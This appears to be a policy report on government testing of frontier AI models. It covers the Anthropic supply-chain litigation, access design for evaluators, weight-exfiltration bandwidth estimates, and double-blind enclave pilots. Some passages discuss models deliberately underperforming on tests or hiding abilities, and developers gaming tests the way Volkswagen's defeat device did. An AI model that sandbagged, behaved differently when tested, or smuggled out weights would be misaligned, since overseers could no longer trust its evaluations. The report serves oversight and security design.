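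Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in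 which it reversed decisions that favoured the executive.

The case gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Developers explain such restrictions to evaluators in much more detail than in public, and the Trade Secrets Act doesn't guarantee that one agency won't use what another has learned. A testing agreement should therefore keep evaluation records away from officials who buy AI models or are in litigation with the developer, though it could make an exception for serious dangers.

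### Who has read the rules

The White House showed its unpublished testing framework to a select group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* reports that the organisers counted 28 signatories. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation, to Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for more. The signatories argue that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could shape the market in those companies' favour and "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies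 it oversees. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, also sees the secrecy as favouring established companies. A developer that has read the framework can plan its release around the review, assign enough staff to it and find out what the government promises to protect. A competitor that has not read it might learn about a requirement only after finishing a model, when a delay does the most harm.

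For now the harm is probably modest. Few small developers make models near the threshold, and the letter names no company that has lost business. The leaked terms also reportedly exempt open models, which would spare their developers the delay. But a start-up can't safely plan around an exemption it has seen only in press reports, and its investors may be unwilling to take that risk. The administration could fix much of this by publishing the procedure and the promises to developers, while keeping the tests and thresholds classified.

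### Who gets the model early

The government also helps choose the trusted partners that receive a covered model early. Suppose two companies sell competing firewalls and only one becomes a partner. That company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its firewall four weeks before its competitor can start, and then advertise that it has done so. It could also use the model to look for flaws in the competitor's product.

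There are good reasons to give some companies access to a model before others. A flaw in software that runs on a billion devices should be fixed before one in software with a thousand users, and giving everyone access at once would end the restriction on the model. A developer choosing alone might also favour its largest customers or its investors. Government involvement could prevent that, but it could also let the administration favour the companies it prefers.

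Outsiders can't tell which has happened because the government has withheld the records that identify the partners. It would help to choose partners by published criteria, such as how many people depend on a company's product and how quickly the company repairs flaws. It would also help to set a fixed date for the head start to end, and to require partners to report any flaws they find in other companies' products to those companies.

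### What a month's delay costs

Even if the government treats every developer fairly, testing before release can delay sales of a finished model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. In 2026, it found that the median lead on this index lasted about 49 days. The framework's 30-day maximum is about 60% of that.

But evaluators can work while the developer runs its own safety tests, writes documentation and prepares servers for release. If the evaluators' test takes *T* days and the developer needs *P* days for this preparation anyway, the test delays release by only *T* − *P* days, or not at all if *P* is longer. The table applies this to a developer that would otherwise lead for 49 days.

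| Situation | Delay added | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day test starts when the model is ready for release | 30 days | 19 days |
| A 30-day test overlaps with 21 days of preparation | 9 days | 40 days |
| A 30-day test delays the closest rival equally | 30 days | 49 days, starting later |

A developer less than 30 days ahead of its rival might lose its entire lead if it waited the full period and the rival didn't. This is a reason to give evaluators early access, though they may have to repeat some tests if the model changes.

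These figures probably overstate the lost sales. Many customers don't switch supplier whenever another model tops an index, and a large developer can keep selling its older models during the test. A start-up with one product and little cash may suffer more from the same delay.

An unplanned interruption can do more damage than a scheduled test. The export controls in June took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for 19 days, nearly 40% of the median lead, when customers were already using them. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

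The government also cannot guarantee equal delay while some competitors are outside the system. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed the best American models on some tasks, such as building website interfaces. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. If an American developer has to wait a month for the US government, companies like Moonshot have more time to catch up.

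### Can developers share findings with each other?

Developers could spare evaluators some work by warning each other about attacks that work on several models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits such agreements.

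A technical warning is unlikely to break either law. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information. The next year Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes, though it set the law to expire unless renewed. The exemption might cover a warning about how to make a model write malware, but it fits a warning about a weakness in a biology filter less well.

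Developers take a much greater risk if they share release dates, prices or plans for computing capacity. A company that learns its rival will be two months late has less reason to hurry or to keep its prices low. An agreement to hold back all their models until each has passed a test would restrict competition more directly, and it might be illegal even if the motive was good. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that defence.

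Government encouragement doesn't necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability either. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved the purchases, but the court held that this gave them no immunity because they hadn't obtained it in the way Congress had specified.

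The safer arrangement is for each developer to report faults to the government evaluator, which then warns the others without naming the source. Each developer can then decide alone what to do. But developers could still face an antitrust case if they used the evaluator to share their release plans with each other.

Developers would need more protection from antitrust law to set common conditions for releasing models. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under federal securities law and is supervised by a government agency. Members of an AI body without similar backing from Congress would be more exposed to antitrust claims.

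### Can testing help newcomers?

Government testing might also make the market more competitive. A bank considering a model from an unknown start-up can't easily judge whether the model is secure, so it may choose a well-known supplier to be safe. A credible public test of the start-up's model would give the bank some of the reassurance it gets from a larger supplier's reputation.

Some buyers may already see government testing as a reason to prefer a supplier. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI are a form of "political insurance" for their business customers. He thought it risky to choose a supplier without such an agreement, especially for a company that wants federal contracts. That preference would hurt start-ups that can't get one. Patience also acknowledged that an agreement doesn't guarantee protection,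 because Anthropic had one with CAISI when the Pentagon designated it a risk.

CAISI's agreements aren't certifications, because the agency hasn't announced a pass mark that a developer could show to customers. There is also no public evidence that a start-up has won business through a CAISI evaluation.

The agency can test an open model without a negotiated agreement, because anyone can download the weights. It has published assessments of Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and could assess open models from small American developers without asking much of them.

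Equal treatment also matters when a model does badly on a test. The administration has considered restricting Chinese models, and David Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting as a "duopoly" that wants to eliminate open-source competition. Evaluators can help answer that charge by applying the same tests to American and Chinese models, because a flaw found in both is a weak reason to ban only one. The public can't make this comparison if the agency publishes the Chinese results and keeps the American ones confidential.

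Certification could itself become an obstacle if buyers demanded it and evaluators were slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects. A start-up might run out of money in that time. For certification to help newcomers, the agency would have to accept applications from any developer, publish its requirements, and keep to a deadline short enough for a small company to survive the wait.

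## What must a secure interface for government evaluators do?

Evaluators can answer most questions about a frontier model without holding a copy of it if they can access it through an interface designed for testing. This interface must let them do more than the customer API allows, and it must control more tightly what leaves the server.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the underlying idea, which is that a developer can let people use a trained model without giving them the model file. Shevlane compares this to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A developer that gives out the file can't take it back or stop the recipient from copying it and passing it on.

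Giving out only part of the file doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that made it produce text, because the chatbot often wrote offensive things. Users couldn't run it without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the chatbot however they liked.

Shevlane distinguishes controls on who may use a model, and for what, from controls that stop users from altering or copying it. Government evaluators need to make some changes that the second kind normally prevents, such as removing a model's refusals or retraining it. Under Shevlane's scheme, a developer can let users make approved changes remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers.

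Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, developed this into a proposal for a "research API" that would give each researcher the least access their work requires. They examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. The APIs of 2023 were adequate for little beyond sending prompts. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 papers on how models work internally did, nor any of the 19 on making models behave as users want.

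### Where to run the model

The choice of location determines who has a chance to steal the weights, and also who can see the government's tests.

| Place | What evaluators could take | What others could take | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through a special API | Outputs, and any internals the interface returns | A thief with an evaluator's credentials could use the model | The prompts and test methods |
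| Developer's premises | What they remember or smuggle out | Little that the developer wasn't already exposed to losing | The prompts, the test methods and perhaps the evaluators' conversations |
| Neutral clean room | Only the results that the operator releases | The operator's staff, or hackers, could copy both the weights and the tests | Little, if the operator keeps the tests private |
| Government or classified system | The weights, if they have enough access to the machine | Other officials or a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights | Almost nothing |

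If the model runs on the developer's servers, the weights don't have to move, and evaluators can work from their own offices with their own tools. But the servers have to read every prompt to answer it, so a dishonest developer could collect the test questions. Officials also can't send classified questions to a system that isn't cleared to handle them.

The developer's premises are well suited to inspecting material that evaluators need to read but not keep, such as source code and training records. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including reading rooms, escorts, visitor screening and a ban on connecting outside devices wirelessly. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. However, the developer controls the building and the network, and the evaluators can't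 easily consult colleagues who stayed behind.

A neutral clean room would belong to neither the developer nor the government. Its operator would receive the weights from the developer and the tests from the government, run the tests and release only the agreed results. The developer couldn't read the tests and the evaluators couldn't copy the weights, but the operator could copy both. If several developers used the same room, a spy would gain more by breaking into it than into any one developer. The operator would also need expensive hardware and the developer's software for running the model, and that software may be secret too. Secure enclaves, which hide a computation from the machine's owner, could reduce how much both sides have to trust the operator.

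A neutral body can also help without hosting the model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests a trusted third party could decide which uses of a model to allow, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme for researchers. A government agency gets access through an agreement or statute, but it could use such a body to settle disputes about what a test requires.

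On a government system, officials can ask classified questions without the developer seeing them, but the developer has to trust the government with a copy of the weights. Disconnecting the system from the internet makes it much harder to hack remotely, but doesn't stop an insider from copying the weights onto a portable disk. The developer also can't switch off a copy it doesn't control.

In 2023, Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). A classified system would have much better security than most of those researchers had, but a leak from it would be just as permanent.

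Testing on the developer's servers is therefore the best default, with visits to its premises to inspect documents and code. A government should ask for a copy of the weights only when the test questions are secret. Even then, developer employees with security clearances could run the machine holding the weights inside a classified site and destroy its disks afterwards.

### How much could someone hide in the outputs?

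Keeping the weights on the server protects them only if nobody can smuggle them out in the model's answers. Evaluators can't do this by asking the model, because it can't read out its own weights. They would need a corrupt employee or malicious software on the server that could read the weights. If the firewall stopped the employee or software from sending the weights out directly, they could be disguised as answers and sent to an evaluator's account.

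Suppose that a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, which makes 10¹² bytes. A token from a vocabulary of about 65,000 can represent two bytes. At 100 tokens a second, one stream of answers carries 200 bytes a second, so sending the whole model takes

10¹² ÷ 200 = 5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 158 years. The time falls quickly if the interface returns more data:

| What the interface returns | Bytes per second | Time to send the whole model |
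|---|---|---|
| Text, one stream | 200 | 158 years |
| Scores for the 20 likeliest tokens, one stream | 8,000 | 4 years |
| Text, 1,000 parallel streams | 200,000 | 58 days |
| Scores for all 100,000 tokens, one stream | 20 million | 14 hours |
| All internal states, one stream | 200 million | 83 minutes |

The second row assumes four bytes for each score and the token it belongs to, and the fourth assumes two bytes for each score. The last assumes a model with 100 layers, each with 10,000 two-byte numbers.

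A thief could halve all these times by compressing each weight to half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. But text that encodes weights directly looks like gibberish. If it had to pass for ordinary prose, each token might carry only two bits instead of 16, which would stretch the 58 days to more than a year.

A developer can use this arithmetic to set an output limit that doesn't obstruct the test. If a model wrote continuously through 3,000 hour-long exercises, it would produce about 2.2 gigabytes of text. A limit of 10 gigabytes would leave plenty of room for that text and let out at most 1% of the weights in their original form. An interface that returned full scores would reach the limit in just over eight minutes. The limit should cover all of an agency's accounts together, since a thief could otherwise divide the weights among them.

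### Who gets in, and for how long

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the work. The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, but most of the controls it recommends apply equally well to officials, because a stolen account is dangerous whoever its owner works for.

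According to the report, stolen credentials and accounts that stay open too long are dangers at every level of access. In August 2025, hackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce, and used them to extract large amounts of data. An evaluation agency that stored its login tokens carelessly could expose a frontier model in the same way.

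Each evaluator should have a personal account, because a shared password would make it impossible to tell who had done what. Evaluators should log in with a hardware key, a small device that is hard to copy remotely. The developer and the agency can agree on how to vet people, but the agency should choose its own testers. Otherwise, the developer could exclude the ones it fears most.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access that their task requires. For example, someone who runs hacking exercises doesn't need the documents on the biology filter. But if the developer sets the limits too narrowly, it effectively decides in advance what the evaluators can find, so they need a quick way to request more access when a result surprises them.

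Access should expire automatically on an agreed date, because people forget to close accounts. The developer also needs to be able to cut off a stolen account immediately. The developer could misuse that power to end an embarrassing test, so the agreement should require it to give the agency a written reason and add any lost days to the deadline. Evaluators should keep the transcripts they already have.

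### Which model is answering?

Evaluators need to know whether the model they test on Friday is the same one they tested on Monday. The developer can identify the model with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. In practice, changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash. The interface should attach hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and sampling settings to every answer. If the developer repairs a filter mid-test, evaluators will then know which tests to repeat.

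A matching hash doesn't prove that the server is using the file. A dishonest developer could attach the right hash to another model's answers, and Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor can't detect this swap from the answers alone. Stronger proof requires attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the model it is running. Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same prompt, because token selection is partly random.

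The developer should keep the tested version available after it releases a successor. Charnock and colleagues point out that this lets other evaluators repeat the tests and makes it harder for the developer to report only its best runs. Storing the weights is cheap, since a trillion bytes fit on an ordinary disk. But keeping the model online occupies expensive chips, so a developer could reasonably ask for a few days' notice before a test.

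The interface should also offer three versions of the model, each with its own hash: the one customers will get, the same model with its filters off, and one with its refusals removed as well. The developer should restrict the last version to fewer people and shorter sessions. The developer might prefer to unlock one subject at a time, so that the cyber team can't ask about pathogens, but that could be hard to do without affecting the model's other abilities.

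### Looking inside without taking anything out

Evaluators can learn a lot from token probabilities without receiving the full list of scores. To calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer, they need only the probability of each token in that answer. Bucknall and Trager describe an option called scoring, in which the user specifies the tokens and the interface returns only their values. For a 500-token answer, it would return 500 numbers instead of 50 million.

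The developer should limit how many different tokens an evaluator can score after the same prompt, because an evaluator could otherwise rebuild the full list of token probabilities piece by piece. It should also prevent evaluators from combining probabilities with adjustable biases, a combination that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

Internal states, or activations, contain even more data, so evaluators should analyse them on the server. To look for signs of lying, for instance, they could train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and receive one score per answer. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations themselves.

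The interviewed researchers disagreed about the limits of this approach. One thought it was possible to map where a model handles some kinds of information without seeing the exact numbers. Another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the model's parts.

Letting evaluators run their own programs on the server is also risky because a program that can read a model's internals might also copy them. The developer could offer a menu of standard operations, such as reading a layer or suppressing a pattern, and inspect any custom program before running it. Evaluators could first write and debug the program on a mock model, an approach Bucknall and Trager attribute to OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. The output limit would also apply to the program's results.

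The same goes for gradients. The full gradient for a single input contains one number for every weight, so it takes up about as much space as the model. The server can use it to improve an attack or update the model, then discard it.

For fine-tuning, evaluators would upload their examples, and the developer's servers would train a private copy of the model. Evaluators would query the copy through the interface, and the developer would delete it after the test.

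Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safety training, though they describe their ratings as indicative. Much of this risk depends on the changed model reaching other users, which the developer can prevent by keeping that copy off the servers that customers use. Evaluators could still query a dangerous model, but they can already do so when the developer gives them a version without refusals.

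### Logs that neither side can rewrite

If a secret leaks, both sides will want to know who had access to it. The interface can make its log tamper-evident by including the previous entry's hash when it calculates the next one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If the developer and the agency exchange the latest hash each evening, neither can rewrite the earlier record without the other being able to detect it.

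Developers and evaluators have a harder time agreeing on what the log should contain, because developers want to see the prompts and evaluators want to keep them private. For this reason, the European Commission can order a developer to switch off logging.

The developer and the agency could each keep part of the log. The developer would record who connected, when, to which model version and how much data the model returned, which is enough to enforce the output limit. The agency would record the prompts and answers, and people outside the testing team would check them for misuse. The developer and the agency could agree in advance on which incidents would let the developer read them. This still depends on the developer's honesty, because the prompts are processed on its servers, where it could secretly keep copies.

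### Keeping agents off other people's networks

When evaluators test an agent, the model usually runs on the developer's servers, but its commands run on a separate machine that the evaluators or a contractor control. That machine should be able to reach only the model and the simulated targets. The evaluators should check this before each set of runs by trying to connect to an outside address, since in Anthropic's 2026 incidents the machines were online because of a misunderstanding.

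A local copy of common software libraries would supply many of the tools that UK AISI left its connection open to get. Evaluators can also use addresses ending in ".test" for fictional targets. Internet standards reserve these addresses for testing, so an agent can't mistake a real company's website for its target.

The agent shouldn't be able to read the credentials that connect it to the model, or it could use them elsewhere. A separate relay can add them to each request. The relay can also stop the agent from planning further steps by blocking its requests to the model, though programs the agent has already started may continue.

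When a test needs the live internet, the relay could allow access only to listed sites, and a person who can stop the run should watch it as it happens.

### What goes wrong in practice

Most of the published complaints come from academics with ordinary accounts. Government evaluators have better access, and they have less reason to criticise developers in public because they depend on the developers' cooperation. But the faults that academics report could also spoil a government test.

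Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they often didn't know exactly which model they were using. One author explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, but after publication heard from several credible sources that this assumption was wrong. OpenAI later published a list matching the models in its papers to their names in its API, which one researcher called "hugely helpful".

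A developer can also change a model or its settings without telling anyone. Mozilla therefore asks for clear version labels and stable versions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Evaluators can look for unannounced changes by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the answers.

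Bugs can distort a test even when the model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and the company admitted that its own evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting. An evaluator who encountered such a fault might underestimate the model's capabilities. Repeated test prompts could reveal some of these faults, but evaluators also need an engineer at the developer who can fix them quickly. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers appoint a dedicated liaison.

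Low rate limits cause trouble mainly in long tests. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at each step. Suppose an exercise takes 500 steps and the history averages 50,000 tokens. Each run sends 25 million tokens to the model, and 3,000 runs send 75 billion. With a limit of two million input tokens a minute, the runs would take 26 days, leaving four days of a 30-day test for everything else. The developer could raise this limit without weakening the protection of its weights, because that protection depends on how much data comes out.

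Cost can restrict a test in the same way. Academics complained to Bucknall and Trager that running enough queries for statistically reliable results was expensive. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, those 75 billion tokens would cost $375,000, almost 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Generous access may be of little use to an evaluator that has to pay full price, so the agreement should specify who pays.

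### The least access that answers the question

Evaluators should first decide what question they need to answer, then ask for the least access that can answer it. This protects the developer and keeps the evaluators from using up a short test on tools and documents they don't need.

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could an ordinary user do? | Prompts to the version customers will get | Developer's servers |
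| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Prompts to a reduced-safeguard version, with tools and high rate limits | Developer's servers |
| How likely is one specific dangerous answer? | Probabilities for the tokens in that answer | Developer's servers |
| How well do the filters work? | Filters that evaluators can switch on and off, with the filters' decisions | Developer's servers, with visits to read sensitive documents |
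| What could someone do with stolen weights? | Fine-tuning of a private copy | Developer's servers |
| Is the model hiding an ability or a loyalty? | Reasoning traces and varied prompts, then fine-tuning or probes if doubts remain | Developer's servers |
| Is the developer selling the model that evaluators tested? | Hashes, backed by attestation if evaluators don't trust the developer | Developer's servers |
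| Does the developer guard the weights well? | Security records, interviews and inspections | Developer's premises |
| Can the model attack a classified network? | Prompts and tools, with a copy of the weights if no cleared server is available | Classified system |

Suppose a new model does worse than its predecessor on hacking exercises but writes much better software. Evaluators would first repeat the exercises with the filters off and the refusals removed. If the score stayed low, they could read the reasoning traces for signs that the model was failing on purpose. They could then fine-tune a private copy on a few solved exercises. A large jump in the score on different exercises would suggest that the model already had the ability. If the score barely moved and the traces looked normal, the evaluators could reasonably stop there. But if a release decision depended on ruling out deliberate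 failure, they would have good reason to ask for probes of the model's internal states.

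## Can each side test or be tested without revealing its secrets?

Evaluators have secrets too. A government may not show a company its classified questions about nuclear weapons, and a developer that sees any test in advance could train its model to pass it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first evaluation designed to hide the questions from a proprietary model's developer and the model's weights from the evaluators. The method works on a small scale, but in that test the evaluators still had to trust Google a lot.

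### What evaluators want to hide

Test questions lose much of their value once a model has trained on them. This can happen without the developer cheating, because questions can end up in the enormous collections of text used for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

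A developer that hosts a test can promise not to keep the prompts, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) questions whether evaluators could verify such a promise. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

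Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need software to recognise an outside test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

Secrecy can also make a test worse. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give much of that help by sharing more about the model, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort. When the questions are classified, evaluators often have to withhold them from the developer.

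### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency's staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed this was the first such test of a frontier model. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know how much either model could have helped a weapons programme.

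After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without showing each other their data. The NNSA couldn't hand over classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels.

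The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

An error rate that small matters because most real conversations are harmless. If 10,000 conversations touched on nuclear matters and ten of them were dangerous, a 1% error rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones.

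The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless after reviewing flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results come from the company, although the NNSA's check of the labels gives the laboratory figures some independent support.

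This arrangement let a company build a defence from secret knowledge without receiving most of it. But artificial prompts can't replace every classified test, because testing a model on an imaginary system can't show whether it would find vulnerabilities in a real one. In June 2026, an official said that US intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used a Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

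### How a double-blind test works

A double-blind test runs inside a secure enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip.

Suppose that a government wants to put 500 secret questions to an unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go roughly as follows:

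1. The developer or the agency rents a server with suitable chips. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, and the chip signs the full set of hashes. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. Each also sends a random number that must appear in the statement, so that nobody can replay an old one.
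4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the agency uploads its questions and marking code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reads and approves the other's code. If part of it is secret, a checking program confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the parties chose beforehand.
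7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

The agency can write and debug its marking code on a mock model beforehand.

Attestation only identifies the software, so a chip would correctly attest to a program that sent all 500 questions to the developer. The agency therefore needs to read the code, and it should be able to rebuild the program from that code and get the same hash. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

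### OpenMined's pilots

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. After partnering with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, OpenMined worked with the institute and Anthropic on a first trial in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

In the trial, GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Claude, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. The evaluators could also see the model's architecture. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest proposing, reading and approving the computation.

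The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two organisations tested it separately. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The AILuminate prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before.

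The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or answers. The technical report is evidence that the procedure works, but readers can't learn anything about Gemini's safety from it because it doesn't give the number of prompts or the scores.

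The secrecy was also less complete than the name suggests. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, and the checking program couldn't cover it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose all this and say AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

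In this test, Google owned both the model and the computers that ran the enclave, and the guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but an agency with classified questions would want a different host and code it could fully inspect.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say the method could be particularly important for cybersecurity and government tests. Those tests probably do need such a method, but neither pilot used classified questions.

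### From one chip to a frontier model

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted links, and according to the 2024 report, the timing of those exchanges could reveal details of the model.

Speed on a single chip is a smaller concern. Both pilot reports cite an NVIDIA estimate that protection slows the H100 by less than 5%, though neither pilot measured the slowdown. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 70 billion weights on protected hardware, and a technique that hides some of the delay by encrypting data before the chip needs it.

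Companies already use similar protection for their customers' data. Google says it serves its latest Gemini models in a protected system built on its own chips. When that system was first released, an outside auditor had checked only its design, and fuller attestation was still to come. Google Cloud also runs part of Apple's private AI service on protected Intel and NVIDIA hardware. These services don't solve the harder problem of getting two organisations to approve each other's secret code. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

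CAISI is also studying this method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March, five months before Google DeepMind announced its pilot. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and gives the example of measuring how AI affects productivity. An agreement of this kind can keep joint results confidential, but this one binds no developer, and NIST has announced no frontier evaluation under it.

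### Secrecy from mathematics alone

Cryptographers have ways to avoid trusting a chip maker, but these need far more computation.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the weights. This would stop a developer from secretly substituting another model. But the developer normally runs the model and sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for auditing models this way assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

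*Multi-party computation* splits the weights and the questions into random-looking pieces and spreads them over several computers. The pieces on any one computer reveal neither secret, so both stay hidden as long as the operators don't combine their pieces.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a developer run its model on encrypted questions and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read.

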